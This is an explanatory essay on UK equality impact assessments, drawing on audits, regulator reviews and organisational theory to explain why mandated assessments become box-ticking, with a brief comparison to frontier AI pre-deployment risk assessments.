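# Why mandated impact assessments become box-ticking and what prevents it: UK equality assessments and frontier AI

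## What is an equality impact assessment, and what does UK law require?

An equality impact assessment (EIA) is a written analysis of how a proposed policy would affect groups that equality law protects, such as disabled people or ethnic minorities. A public body writes it before deciding on the policy. Pyper (2013), in *The Public Sector Equality Duty and Equality Impact Assessments*, a House of Commons Library briefing, called the practice widespread, although the main equality statute does not require it. The method is older than the British law. Conley, in *A review of available information on the use of impact assessment*, written for Northern Ireland's equality regulator, recounts that policy-makers adapted it from environmental assessment to study effects on women and men, and that in 1995 a United Nations conference in Beijing asked governments to seek such an analysis before making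 policy decisions.

### The duty behind the document

In England, Scotland and Wales the legal reason for writing an EIA is the public sector equality duty, which is section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*. Whenever a public authority exercises its functions, it must have "due regard" to three needs:

- to eliminate discrimination, harassment, victimisation and anything else the Act prohibits;
- to advance equality of opportunity between those who have a particular protected characteristic and those who lack it;
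- to foster good relations between those same groups.

Advancing equality of opportunity means, in particular, reducing disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic, meeting different needs, and encouraging people to take part in activities where their group is underrepresented. Fostering good relations means tackling prejudice and promoting understanding. To comply, an authority may have to treat some people more favourably than others, but it must still follow the Act's rules on discrimination.

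The nine protected characteristics are race, sex, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The first eight count towards all three aims. Marriage and civil partnership counts only towards eliminating prohibited conduct, and only in connection with work, as the UK government explains in its guidance, *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023). The duty binds almost 200 listed authorities and types of authority, from police forces to state schools. It also binds private bodies when they carry out public functions, such as running a prison.

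Parliament did not define "due regard". The government interprets it to mean that an authority must properly consider the three aims and how they relate to the task, then decide how much weight to give them. The law does not require a particular outcome, so a council may lawfully take a decision that leaves disabled people worse off, provided the decision is not unlawful discrimination and the council understood its effect. The effort should also be proportionate to what is at stake. Reforming a tax or a benefit probably calls for a detailed assessment, while buying office equipment may need only a brief look at the effect on disabled people. The courts have had to supply most of the detail, and they look for conscious, open-minded consideration.

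This duty concerns how people think before they decide. Officials write EIAs largely because nobody can inspect that thinking directly. But an official can write an EIA without doing the thinking it is supposed to record.

### From the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry to a single duty

Britain had a weak version of the duty long before 2010. The Race Relations Act 1976 required local authorities, but no other public bodies, to make arrangements with regard to racial equality. Pyper quotes a 1985 complaint by the Commission for Racial Equality, then the regulator, that the wording was so vague that it might be unenforceable against a council that had "done next to nothing".

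This changed after Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, was murdered in a racist attack in London in 1993. Sir William Macpherson's public inquiry concluded in February 1999 that institutional racism in the Metropolitan Police had marred the murder investigation, and that other agencies, including those responsible for housing and education, had the same problem. Parliament responded in 2000 with a race equality duty on all public authorities. A disability duty came into force in December 2006 and a sex equality duty in April 2007. Vera Baird, the Solicitor General who helped take the 2010 Act through Parliament, said the purpose was to leave behind "a passive model of waiting for discrimination to occur". The Scottish Government's *Equality Outcomes and Mainstreaming Report 2013* gives the same origin and the same aim of changing institutions before they do harm.

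Section 75 of the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, a product of the Good Friday peace agreement, already required due regard to equality of opportunity in Northern Ireland. Conley treats it as the model for the slightly later duties in the rest of the UK.

The race, disability and sex duties each came with detailed regulations, called the "specific duties", which according to Conley contained the requirements to assess impact and consult people. The 2010 Act merged the three duties into one, which covered more characteristics and took effect in April 2011. But it left the specific duties to ministers in each nation, who made different choices.

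### Where an assessment is compulsory

Wales has the most detailed rules. Under *The Equality Act 2010 (Statutory Duties) (Wales) Regulations 2011*, an authority must make arrangements for assessing the likely impact of the policies it proposes, and must involve people with protected characteristics or their representatives in the assessments. If the likely impact is substantial, the authority must publish a report that covers the evidence, the results and any decision it took because of them.

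In Scotland, an authority must assess a new or revised policy "where and to the extent necessary" to fulfil the equality duty. *The Equality Act 2010 (Specific Duties) (Scotland) Regulations 2012*, as originally made, also require it to consider relevant evidence and take account of the assessment's results while developing the policy. Conley points out that they do not require it to consult anyone. Considering whether an assessment is necessary does not count as an assessment, so an authority cannot stop at a preliminary check. The duty to publish covers only policies that the authority decides to apply. If a Scottish council drops a plan because of an assessment, the public may never see that assessment, so published EIAs probably understate how often the process changes anything.

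England has no such requirement because the old one lapsed with the three earlier duties. *The Equality Act 2010 (Specific Duties and Public Authorities) Regulations 2017* require authorities to publish information every year showing that they comply with the general duty, and to set at least one specific, measurable equality objective every four years. Neither task concerns a particular decision. According to NHS guidance, an EIA in England is good practice but not a legal requirement. English bodies still write them because section 149 applies and because the government advises that written records from the time of the decision are the easiest way to prove compliance. In 2026, for example, officials prepared an *Equality impact assessment* to help ministers decide whether to approve an updated code before laying it in Parliament.

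Northern Ireland has a separate system, whose protected categories include political opinion and having dependants. Schedule 9 to the *Northern Ireland Act 1998* requires public authorities to submit an "equality scheme" to the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland, setting out how they will assess policies and consult on them. An authority must take any assessment it has carried out into account when making its decision. When it publishes the results, it must describe any consideration it gave to reducing the policy's harm or choosing a different policy. People directly affected by a breach of the scheme can complain to the Commission, which must either investigate or explain why not.

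The most important difference between the guidance for Northern Ireland and Great Britain is how they treat alternatives. The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland places mitigation and alternative policies "at the heart" of an assessment and tells authorities to develop different options. The UK government's guidance for Great Britain lists as a myth the idea that officials must weigh the equality effects of every option, and advises them to "stick to the decision at hand". That is a sensible way to save time, but officials who assess a single option can only decide whether to keep, change or drop it, without learning whether another would have been better.

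The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the equality regulator for Great Britain, can examine whether an authority is complying with equality law and demand that it fix any failures. The EHRC, or people and groups affected by a decision, can also ask for a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body made the decision lawfully, not whether the decision was wise. The court can cancel the decision with a quashing order, but the body may then decide again and may well reach the same answer.

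### The steps, in an invented example

The EHRC's guide for English bodies divides the work into ten steps, which Local Government Lawyer lists in *Equalities watchdog issues guides on considering equality in policy making*. The Northern Irish version has seven steps in much the same sequence. Suppose a council wants to close a day centre that 120 people use, saving £300,000 a year. The council and all the figures are invented.

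In September, five months before councillors vote, an officer does the **screening**, a short first check on whether the proposal needs a full assessment. This one clearly does, because most people who come to the centre are old or disabled. If the proposal had been to replace the council's printers, the officer might have noted why no full assessment was needed and stopped there.

The authority next gathers **evidence**. Attendance records show that 66 of the 120 people are disabled, 84 are over 65, and many are both. They also show that 38 cannot use an ordinary bus. The nearest similar centre is four miles away and has 45 free places. Under the government's guidance, an authority should find gaps in its evidence and fill them, within reason, and it is not enough to plead that it has no evidence.

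For the **consultation**, officers talk to the people who use the centre, their families and the staff. In the government's own example, about a care home, the council does the same and also checks whether other homes nearby would suit the residents. The officers learn that 22 relatives, 19 of them women, can hold down a job only because the centre opens on weekdays. The records could not have shown this. Caring for someone is not a protected characteristic, but here it is closely linked to sex, so they include it in the assessment.

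The officers can now describe the **likely effects** fairly precisely. Even if every free place at the other centre goes to someone from this one, 75 people will have nowhere to go. That is far more useful to a councillor than "negative impact: age, disability".

Under **mitigation**, the officers look for ways to reduce the harm and estimate what two alternatives would save. Opening three days a week instead of five would save £110,000 a year. Extending the other centre and running a minibus to it would save £190,000 a year, starting in the second year.

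The councillors make the decision. They cannot delegate the duty to their staff, so they must see an accurate summary before they vote. At that point all three options, including closure, are still open, and nobody has given the staff notice or found a buyer for the building.

The council carries out **monitoring** six months after the vote. It telephones the 120 households, counts how many people now attend another service, and reports the number to the councillors, who can revise the arrangements.

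Here is the same closure with a different assessment. The council's leaders write the £300,000 saving into the budget in November, tell the staff in December and agree to sell the building. In January an officer opens the EIA template and pastes census figures for the whole borough into the evidence section. The consultation is an online survey asking how the council should manage the closure. The officer enters "some negative impact" for age and disability and "neutral" for everything else. The mitigation section says staff will "signpost users to alternative provision", without saying how many places there are, and the monitoring entry reads "ongoing". The report to councillors contains one line confirming that an EIA exists.

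Every section of that form is complete, and the officer may even have worked hard on it. But if the officer had discovered the 75 people with nowhere to go, it would have been too late to matter, because the council had already committed the money and the building.

### Box-ticking, and three questions to keep apart

Box-ticking is completing an assessment in a way that could not have changed the decision it accompanies. If the first council read everything, thought hard and still closed the centre, that would not be box-ticking, because a different finding could have led it to a different decision. Even sixty careful pages are box-ticking if they arrive after the real decision, whereas a half-page note is not if it reaches the right person in time.

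The definition makes box-ticking hard to detect from outside, because a reader who has only the finished form must guess what would have happened if its contents had been different. Useful clues include whether the form predates the commitment, whether it compares real options, and whether the people who decided ever read it, though none of these is proof.

There are three separate questions to ask about any assessment: whether it was done, whether it informed the decision, and whether the outcome was better than it would otherwise have been. A document is enough to show that the assessment was done, and both imaginary councils have one. Showing that it informed the decision takes drafts, minutes and dates, and only the first council has a good claim to that. Whether the outcome was better depends on what happened to the 120 people, and the answer may differ from the other two. The second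 council might be lucky if a charity opened a new centre nearby, while the first might choose the minibus on good evidence and then find that hardly anyone will ride in it. The equality duty applies to the decision and affects the outcome only indirectly, because due regard requires no particular outcome.

The same questions apply to pre-deployment risk assessments of frontier AI models, which are much newer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws usually define the category by the computing power used in training. In a pre-deployment risk assessment, which some laws now require, the developer analyses the serious harms a model could cause before releasing it or putting it to use. Like an EIA, the assessment forecasts harm to other people and is written by the organisation that will make the decision and usually wants to go ahead. In both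 cases, an outsider can easily check that the document exists but can hardly tell whether it affected the decision. The comparison has limits, because AI developers are companies rather than councils and have no register of the people their models might harm. But British public bodies have been assessing equality under legal duties for more than twenty years, with auditors and judges reviewing the results, while AI developers have only just begun.

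## Do equality impact assessments inform decisions?

British public bodies usually produce the equality assessments that regulations or their own rules require. Auditors, the EHRC and a Scottish Parliament committee have looked for signs that these assessments affect decisions, and have found few. They have good evidence of late starts, thin research and missing follow-up, but weaker evidence about influence, because they mostly read finished assessments and talked to the staff who oversee them, and did not follow decisions as people made them.

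### The 2022 audit in Wales

The widest review is the Auditor General for Wales's *Equality Impact Assessments: more than a tick box exercise?* (2022), which looked at 44 public bodies. The audit team read 29 completed assessments and interviewed equality officers, the staff who advise their colleagues on equality law. The team could learn a good deal from this evidence about how the Welsh public sector organises the work, but 29 assessments were too few to compare one body's with another's.

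Only 24 of the 44 bodies screened their proposals. Others had dropped screening, some because they feared that an officer who did not want to write a full assessment could answer the screening questions so that none seemed necessary. That fear is reasonable, but if staff must assess everything in full, they have less time for the few proposals that could really hurt someone, and they will be tempted to copy text from one form to the next.

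Assessments also often started late. Officials can use a late assessment to adjust how they carry out a decision, for instance by giving people more notice before a service closes. They can rarely use it to choose a different policy.

Half of the bodies (22) had some form of quality assurance, in which someone other than the author checks the assessment. This check is the last chance to send back a weak assessment before it reaches decision-makers.

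Equality officers generally told the auditors that they knew of no decision-maker who had challenged an assessment. This is the most direct evidence on whether assessments influence decisions. Challenging one is easy. For example, a councillor only has to ask why the form rates the effect on disabled people as "neutral" when the plan is to close the only step-free building in town. The officers may have missed some challenges, because they do not sit in every meeting and a leader may raise doubts privately with the head of a department. The assessments might also have been so good that nobody needed to question them, though the quality problems that other reviewers found make this hard to believe. But if leaders regularly sent assessments back, somebody would probably have asked the equality officers to help rewrite them, so the fact that they could not recall a case is some evidence that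 challenges were rare.

Almost nobody monitored what happened after a policy took effect. An assessment is a forecast, and officials who never check their forecasts cannot get better at making them. An officer who wrote "no significant impact" about last year's change to bus fares will write it again this year, because nobody has told them it was wrong. Without monitoring, public bodies also cannot tell from their own records whether anyone ended up better off.

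### A closer look at one council

Audit Wales, the Auditor General's office, returned to Cardiff Council because earlier audits of the council's leisure services, workforce and buildings had found it taking strategic decisions without any equality assessment, against its own published strategy. According to Audit Wales's *Equality Impact Assessment Review* (2024), the council's senior managers received a monthly report from April 2023 on every paper going to the Cabinet, the group of councillors who take its main decisions. The report showed whether each paper needed an assessment and whether one was ready. If an assessment was missing, the managers could have it written or delay the decision.

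This is a sensible way to deal with missing documents, but a manager reading the monthly list learns only that an assessment exists. Audit Wales found that the council had no arrangements for monitoring the quality of its assessments. The auditors did their fieldwork in April and May 2023, the first two months of the monthly check, which was too soon to know whether managers would ever delay a decision because of it.

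The auditors also read a small sample of assessments. Officers had started some of them early and updated them as the policy developed, as they should. In others, officers wrote that they would consult the people affected after the council had decided "in principle" what to do. The auditors found that the council had made some of these in-principle decisions without seeing a completed assessment. Several people who used council services had complained to the auditors that the consultation was for show because the council had effectively made up its mind.

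A council can reverse an in-principle decision, but officials will already have begun to plan around it. English and Welsh courts have long required public consultations to take place while the proposal is still at a formative stage, which is one of the four Gunning principles for fair consultation. Audit Wales accepted that the Welsh equality regulations do not themselves impose these principles, but thought the council would do better to follow them when involving people in an equality assessment.

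The council's written guidance had a less obvious fault. It required officers to consult people only on proposals that might have a significant negative impact, whereas the regulations require the council to involve people in every assessment. This made the guidance circular, because an officer could decide without consulting anyone that a proposal would do little harm, and that decision removed the need to consult. If the officer was wrong about, say, how people with dementia find their way around a redesigned library, nothing in the procedure would have exposed the mistake.

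The auditors warned that their sample might not represent the council's work as a whole. They also did not examine how councillors or officials used the assessments when making decisions. Their fairly thorough audit of a single council showed that assessments sometimes came too late to inform a decision, but it did not establish whether assessments completed in time did so.

### The EHRC's findings on quality

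The EHRC's 2026 review covered more of Wales. *Watchdog highlights shortcomings in equality impact assessments by Welsh councils*, in Local Government Lawyer, reports that the EHRC analysed published assessments and gathered the views of equality leads from 10 councils. The regulator found that the assessments often lacked solid evidence, clear analysis of how a policy would affect different groups, and real engagement with the people concerned. Monitoring was again the weakest stage. The Auditor General had found almost none four years earlier.

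The EHRC concluded overall that councils seemed to have the necessary procedures, but that there was "not yet consistent evidence" that they systematically used them to inform decisions. Many assessments did not show how the information in them had shaped the council's decision. This finding is about records, so a council might have thought carefully but documented it badly. However, where the likely impact was substantial, Welsh publication rules make a gap in the record a failing in itself.

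Most councils published their assessments inside the reports that go to their cabinets. This is mildly encouraging, because cabinet members at least had the assessment when they made the decision. They may not have read it, since it is usually an appendix to a report that can run to hundreds of pages, including appendices.

The review also found that councils varied considerably. The better ones combined local population figures with wider statistics, trends in who used a service, and conversations with people who had relevant experience. Where the chief executive treated the equality duty as a priority, staff more consistently completed their assessments and put the resulting actions into their delivery plans. This is the closest the Welsh evidence comes to a comparison, and it suggests that leaders can influence whether an assessment leads to anything. But it comes from staff at a handful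 of councils, and a chief executive who cares about equality might well make fairer decisions without any assessment.

In earlier research, the EHRC also judged a large proportion of assessments to be poor in content, according to Advance HE, a charity that works with universities. Often one officer, or a few, wrote the whole assessment without involving anyone from the groups it described. Some of the people writing assessments confused consulting on a policy with consulting on its equality effects. A council planning to close a swimming pool, for example, might ask residents whether they support the closure but not ask the women who attend the pool's only female session where else they could swim, and so not learn how the closure would affect them. The EHRC also complained of a lack of "imaginative and inquisitive thinking".

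### Scotland

The Scottish evidence is about the equality duty as a whole, of which assessments are only one part. In 2018 the EHRC published a study of Scotland's specific duties, which also require public bodies to publish pay gaps and set equality goals. The study found limited evidence of change for people with protected characteristics. The EHRC concluded that a public body could meet the requirements "without investing substantially in producing or demonstrating change".

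That summary appears in *The Operation of the Public Sector Equality Duty in Scotland*, which the Scottish Parliament's equalities committee published in September 2025 after its own inquiry. The committee received 51 written submissions and held three sessions with witnesses in March 2025. It concluded that the duty was not having the effect on people's lives that Parliament had intended, and that public bodies focused too much on following the process.

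Witnesses disagreed, mostly along predictable lines, about how well public bodies understood the duty. A senior manager at Police Scotland told the committee that the duty "runs root and branch through policing". Campaigners were scathing, and Jatin Haria, who runs the Coalition for Racial Equality and Rights, described a process concerned with how much public bodies could publish and "what they can get away with saying". Neither view is strong evidence by itself, since police managers have reason to defend their record and campaigners to attack it.

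The testimony of Andrew Groundwater, head of human resources at Orkney Islands Council, is more persuasive because he was talking about his own sector and had nothing obvious to gain. He said he was concerned that compliance and process sometimes took precedence over results, both nationally and locally. The EHRC similarly told the committee that public bodies were relatively good at publishing what they had to publish, but that the quality of the work, when it came to effects on people, was "a bit more hit and miss".

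Vic Valentine of the Scottish Trans Alliance testified that public authorities ask about LGBT people when a subject is plainly relevant to them, such as access to a particular kind of healthcare, but can be completely unaware of inequalities in housing, homelessness or social security. An official with that blind spot who revises a housing policy will write "no impact" and believe it. The result for people looking for a home is the same as if the official had been indifferent, and reviewers would have trouble telling the two apart from the finished form.

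Councils told the committee that they lacked the data to do better. Martin Ingram, a solicitor at Aberdeenshire Council, said that authorities, especially remote ones, struggled to get useful information from consultations because it was hard to reach the right people. Several councils wanted a national dataset. This would help with large groups, but councils don't always need more statistics. Groundwater said that fewer than 10 people in Orkney use British Sign Language as their main language. A council that wanted to know how a new appointment system would affect them could ask them all directly.

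Groups on opposite sides of Scotland's dispute over sex and gender were also dissatisfied with the duty. Women Won't Wheesht, which campaigns for women's sex-based rights, argued that if the duty worked, public bodies would consider women's needs before issuing guidance that might be unlawful. Some members of the committee asked whether equality assessments took account of a balanced range of views. These critics and the Scottish Trans Alliance want very different policies, so they are probably not dissatisfied only because they lost an argument. But their dissatisfaction does not show what would have happened if officials had written better assessments, because people who fully understand a policy's effects may still disagree about what to do.

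The committee heard from people who chose to take part, and it did not trace any policy from its first draft to its effects. National trends cannot show whether assessments informed decisions either. The EHRC's 2023 review of equality in Scotland found mixed results, and the regulator noted that the duty cannot address every cause of inequality. Pay, health and housing would have changed for many other reasons during those years, including the pandemic.

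The Scottish Government seems to have accepted some of the criticism long before the inquiry. In a consultation that opened in December 2021, it proposed requiring public bodies to assess policies as early as possible and involve people with experience of the problem. It missed its April 2025 target for the reforms, and Close the Gap, which campaigns on women's employment, told the committee that only two minor changes were left. Engender's *Joint Statement from Equality Stakeholders on the Public Sector Equality Duty* (2026), which Scottish equality organisations issued on 24 November, welcomed forthcoming changes on pay gaps and equality goals. But it called compliance poor and enforcement weak, and criticised the government's new programme for not committing to reform the duty itself.

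### The 2013 review and the problem of budgets

An Independent Steering Group reviewed the duty for the UK government much earlier, reporting in September 2013. NatCen, a social research institute, interviewed staff at public bodies for the review. The group found broad support for the duty's principles and wide variation in practice. It concluded that it was too early to judge the duty's impact conclusively, which was reasonable because the duty had been in force for less than two and a half years. Even with more time, interviews could show how staff experienced the work but not what they would have decided without it.

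Budgets are a particularly hard test for equality impact assessments, because ministers make many decisions at once and the effects add up. In an invented example, a government makes three changes in the same year, and a disabled woman loses £8 a week in housing support, £12 in disability benefit and £5 in help with her council tax. Officials assessing each change separately might describe her loss as modest and suggest that she could draw on other support, which the other two changes are cutting. They would see that she has lost £25 a week only if they added the three losses together.

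Critics of the Treasury have concentrated on this kind of omission. The Treasury's published analyses of the combined effect of tax and benefit changes sorted households by income. The Women's Budget Group, a network of feminist economists, has long objected that figures for whole households hide who within them gains or loses. If a reform takes £30 a week from a mother and gives £30 to her husband, the household's income stays the same. *Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2014), by Howard Reed and Jonathan Portes, estimated the combined effects for different protected groups. The study, which Landman Economics and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) produced for the EHRC, found that families with a disabled member lost more on average than families without one, and concluded that this sort of analysis was feasible.

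Their work undermines the excuse that nobody could have known. But even if ministers had seen the figures, they might have judged that reducing the deficit was more important, which the duty would have allowed.

The Welsh Government has gone further than the Treasury by building equality into its budget process, with a Strategic Integrated Impact Assessment and an advisory group on equality. But the Wales Centre for Public Policy, in *The Welsh Government's use of policy tools for mainstreaming equalities*, reported concerns about how far either had affected budget decisions. It also found a general sense that the government's engagement with equality groups had improved, so better engagement may not do much to change how a government spends its money.

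### Assessments that did change something

In a few documented cases, an assessment did inform the decision. One of the clearest comes from Wales, where a bus interchange was altered after people with low vision visited it. The visitors could point to particular faults, which the people responsible for the building could then fix. A hypothetical example is a pillar the same colour as the floor, or a pavement edge that is hard to tell from the bus lane. Somebody at a desk would not learn this from looking up how many people in the area have a visual impairment.

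This is good evidence that the views of affected people can improve a design. It is less clear how much the written assessment contributed. The improvement came from the visit, which a thoughtful architect might have arranged without any legal duty. But many architects do not arrange such visits, so a procedure that makes them do so has some value even if nobody reads the resulting form.

The interchange was also a fairly easy case. Everyone involved wanted a building that people could use, and the visitors were suggesting a better way to achieve it. When a council has to save £300,000, an assessment that exposes serious harm gets in the way, so the interchange doesn't show that assessments work equally well for budget cuts.

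The EHRC's 2026 review included case studies of Welsh councils that had used assessments well, and Audit Wales found officers in Cardiff who revised their assessments as a policy took shape. These examples show that assessments can be useful, but not how often they are, because reviewers pick good examples to teach others and nobody has compared the number of such cases with the number of assessments that changed nothing.

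### Influence that leaves no trace

The reviews may understate how much assessments influence decisions. Suppose a council considers 100 proposals in a year. In five cases, officials find such serious harm in an early assessment that they drop the proposal. In another 15, an officer talks to the equality team in the first week, realises that the plan would shut out wheelchair users, and changes it before writing anything down. The other 80 go ahead unchanged. The council publishes 95 assessments, leaving out the five abandoned plans. The 15 improved proposals now have little wrong with them, so officers write "no negative impact" on their forms, just as an officer who had never considered equality would. An auditor who read all 95 would see no sign of influence, although the process had affected a fifth of the council's proposals.

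Readers can also give an assessment too much credit. If an officer had always planned to keep the service open on Saturdays but lists this under "mitigation", a reader will think the assessment led to it. Officials who know that an auditor or a judge may read the form have good reason to write it this way.

Nobody knows which of these errors is larger. But the hidden influence in the imaginary council depends on officers starting the assessment early, and the Welsh reviewers repeatedly found that they started late. An assessment written the week before a vote cannot have changed the proposal six months earlier. The equality duty itself may have changed it, by making officials think about disabled people from the start, but that would be an effect of the duty, and the document would only record it. Hidden influence therefore probably makes assessments somewhat more effective than the reviews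 suggest, but not enough to overturn the reviews' conclusions.

None of these reviewers compared decisions made with an assessment to similar decisions made without one, which would be a better test. The sequence of audits in Cardiff comes closest to a before-and-after study, but the change there was in whether senior managers checked that the document existed. A proper comparison is possible in Britain because Welsh councils have to assess their policies, English councils do not, and both have spent years cutting the same sorts of services. Researchers could pair similar Welsh and English councils that were each planning to close day centres, collect the options that officials were considering at the start, and see which ones survived. They would also have to interview the councillors who voted and ask former users of the centres what had happened to them.

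## Why do assessments turn into box-ticking?

An official can write a useless assessment simply because she has to assess a policy she is responsible for delivering, and her boss will judge her on the delivery. She does not need to be lazy, cynical or opposed to equality.

Ruth is an imaginary official who manages repairs for a council with 9,000 homes. She has proposed closing the phone line for reporting leaks and broken boilers and having tenants use an app instead, which would save £180,000 a year. She believes in the plan, and she may be right. Her director wants the app running by 1 April. In January somebody reminds her that she needs an equality impact assessment.

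By then the council has paid the software company and told the call centre staff that their jobs will end. If Ruth discovered now that several hundred elderly tenants could not use the app, she could print a leaflet or run a drop-in session at the library, but she could hardly keep the phone line. Starting late also makes it harder to find out whether tenants can use the app, because interviews take weeks and she has few left before April.

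She is also checking her own work. Ruth and her colleagues tried the app at their desks and found it easy, so she honestly believes "neutral" is the right answer for most groups. Real policy-makers make the same mistake. Cairns's *Gender Mainstreaming & ‘Equality Proofing’ in British Law-Making* quotes a Scottish Executive report on a Dutch plan to restructure secondary schools. The plan's designers thought it was gender-neutral, but an assessment showed that it would reinforce the separation of the sexes within the system. The designers seem to have been sincere, so asking them whether the plan was neutral would not have exposed the problem. Ruth also has a reason not to look very hard, because if she finds a problem she will have to tell her director that the app will be late, and nobody will raise it in her appraisal if a tenant gives up on reporting a leak.

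The council's template has a row for each protected characteristic and a choice of "positive", "neutral" or "negative". This does some good, because Ruth might not otherwise have thought about pregnant tenants, who may need their heating back sooner than most. But she can complete the assessment in an afternoon just by filling in every row. She would learn more by asking how the tenants who phone most often would manage without a phone line, and the template has no row for that. Cairns warns that when officials must check everything for its effect on equality, they may do so routinely and without much thought. Some may also skip further analysis because they assume somebody else has checked or will check.

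Finally, Ruth's readers mostly want to hear that all is well. The council's lawyer wants to know that an assessment exists. The councillors have fourteen other items on the agenda, and a finding of "neutral" lets them move on. If Ruth wrote that 400 tenants might lose their only way of reporting a repair, she would face an hour of questions and perhaps a postponed vote. Everybody in the department remembers how badly the evening went for a colleague who once wrote something like that.

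### A small model of Ruth's choice

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong these pressures are. Let C be the extra cost of a real inquiry compared with just filling in the form. For Ruth this is £8,000, which would pay for staff and interpreters to telephone 300 tenants. Let p be the chance that somebody challenges the decision in court, here 1%, and let L be the council's loss if the decision falls, here £200,000 in legal costs and delayed savings. If there is a challenge, the council's chance of losing is q1 = 0.4 with a thin record and q2 = 0.1 with the record of a real inquiry. V is the value that Ruth herself puts on a better decision. She will choose the real inquiry only if

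C < pL(q1 − q2) + V

With a thin record, the council's expected legal loss is 1% × 0.4 × £200,000, or £800. With a real inquiry it is £200. The inquiry therefore reduces the expected legal loss by £600 but costs £8,000, so V must exceed £7,400 for Ruth to inquire. If she cared only about the legal risk, the chance of a challenge would have to rise above 13% before she would inquire.

V depends on Ruth's position as well as her conscience. Suppose the interviews have a one-in-four chance of revealing a problem, and fixing it would be worth £60,000 to the tenants. The expected benefit is £15,000, nearly twice the cost, so the council ought to want the inquiry. But Ruth has a deadline and will get no credit for the discovery. If she counts only a tenth of the benefit, V is £1,500, and she fills in the form without doing the interviews. If the council can no longer change the plan, the inquiry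 is worth nothing even to the tenants. V can be negative if bad news would stop a project that her promotion depends on.

The model probably overstates the legal threat, because it treats the council's losses as Ruth's own, and she may have changed jobs by the time a judge hears the case. But officials don't know the chance of a challenge, and nervous ones may overestimate it. Even if Ruth believed it was 5%, the threat would be worth only £3,000.

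The problem gets worse if a court will accept documents alone, because Ruth then has a third option. She can spend £400 on polishing the record, adding census tables, the right headings and a paragraph about case law without speaking to any tenants. If judges cannot distinguish this from a real inquiry, the council's chance of losing still falls to 0.1. The table gives the expected cost of each option, excluding V.

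| | 1% chance of challenge | 20% chance of challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Thin record | £800 | £16,000 |
| Polished record, no inquiry | £600 | £4,400 |
| Real inquiry | £8,200 | £12,000 |

When challenges are common, a real inquiry is cheaper than a thin record, even if Ruth puts no value on a better decision. But the polished record is £7,600 cheaper than the inquiry in both columns, so more litigation would only give her a reason to buy better paperwork. Judges could prevent this without catching every polished record. If they saw through enough of them for the council to lose 30% of those cases, the polished record would cost £12,400 at the higher rate of challenge, making the real inquiry the cheapest choice by a small margin.

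### Courts that accept the paperwork

The best evidence on whether judges can tell paperwork from real compliance comes from American employment law. Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology, used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which organisations shape the meaning of the laws that are supposed to control them. When a law is vague about what employers must do, they create anti-discrimination policies, equality offices and complaint procedures to show that they take it seriously. These spread until managers and lawyers regard them as normal, and judges eventually treat them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law.

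Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had such policies. They were most likely to do so when the employee lacked clout, or when the judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as the employer's motives.

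Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* to study who won. The employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each policy or procedure that the judge accepted without examining it, and about 70% lower for each one that the judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined policy was therefore worth almost as much to an employer as one found adequate, and judges accepted policies unexamined nearly twice as often as they examined them and found them adequate. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman who said her supervisor had harassed her would have had to complain first to that supervisor. The court acknowledged this flaw but said that "any reasonable policy will do" and counted the procedure in the employer's favour.

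Written opinions don't show whether the paperwork persuaded the judges or whether they cited it after making up their minds. Krieger and colleagues doubt that the second explanation accounts for the whole association, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who generally favour employees, and persisted in a type of ruling in which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

These findings apply only partly to the equality duty. The American judges were deciding whether an employer had discriminated, while a British judge has to decide whether a public body properly considered equality, and a written record is much more direct evidence of that. But a court cannot observe a public body's thinking, and the American judges relied most on paperwork when they could not observe something directly. British courts can look beyond the paperwork. *Does the law think that black lives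 matter?* (Olatokun, 2021) describes the 2020 *Bridges* case, in which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its facial recognition cameras. The police had not understood the software well enough to rule out bias against Black people and women.

### Why organisations keep paper and practice apart

Edelman built on an older theory of why organisations adopt procedures they hardly use. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations set up many departments, policies and programmes because society regards them as proper. These bring the organisation money and trust and protect it from accusations of negligence, whether or not they help with the work. When the official procedures get in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps them but carries on working largely without them, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling".

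They expected this to happen most where outsiders cannot easily judge the results. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has educated a child, or whether a council's policy has been fair to disabled tenants. They also described how goals become vague, inspection becomes a ceremony, and information about results disappears, as when hospitals try to ignore their cure rates. Public bodies that write equality assessments but almost never monitor what happens afterwards fit this description well.

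Their closest parallel to an equality assessment is the economic forecast that a company attaches to its plans. Such forecasts help win over investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If the plan fails, the managers can point to the forecast to show they were prudent. Ruth's form likewise helps her get the app through committee in February and will help the council's lawyers if anyone sues in June.

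Meyer and Rowan's article explains how box-ticking can survive in an organisation full of conscientious people. An organisation runs on the assumption that everyone else is doing their job properly. In Ruth's council, the councillors trust the lawyer to have checked the assessment, the lawyer trusts Ruth, and Ruth trusts the template. Each of them is behaving reasonably, but nobody has asked the tenants. The article is a theory, with hypotheses for others to test, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupling is harmful overall.

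Auditing the assessments may not help much. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that auditing had spread through organisations as a kind of ritual. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) draw on the book to argue that organisations really do carry out the audits, and often create special units to deal with them, but that those units have little to do with the organisation's main purpose. This could happen with equality assessments too. An auditor can count the committee papers that have an assessment attached far more easily than the tenants who have stopped reporting leaks, so the council builds a system for tracking assessments, and the next auditor can inspect that system.

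Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that the habit of leaving an audit trail tends to reproduce itself and expand. He also says auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add some. That seems right, because a council that cannot say which policies it has assessed is unlikely to know which ones cause harm.

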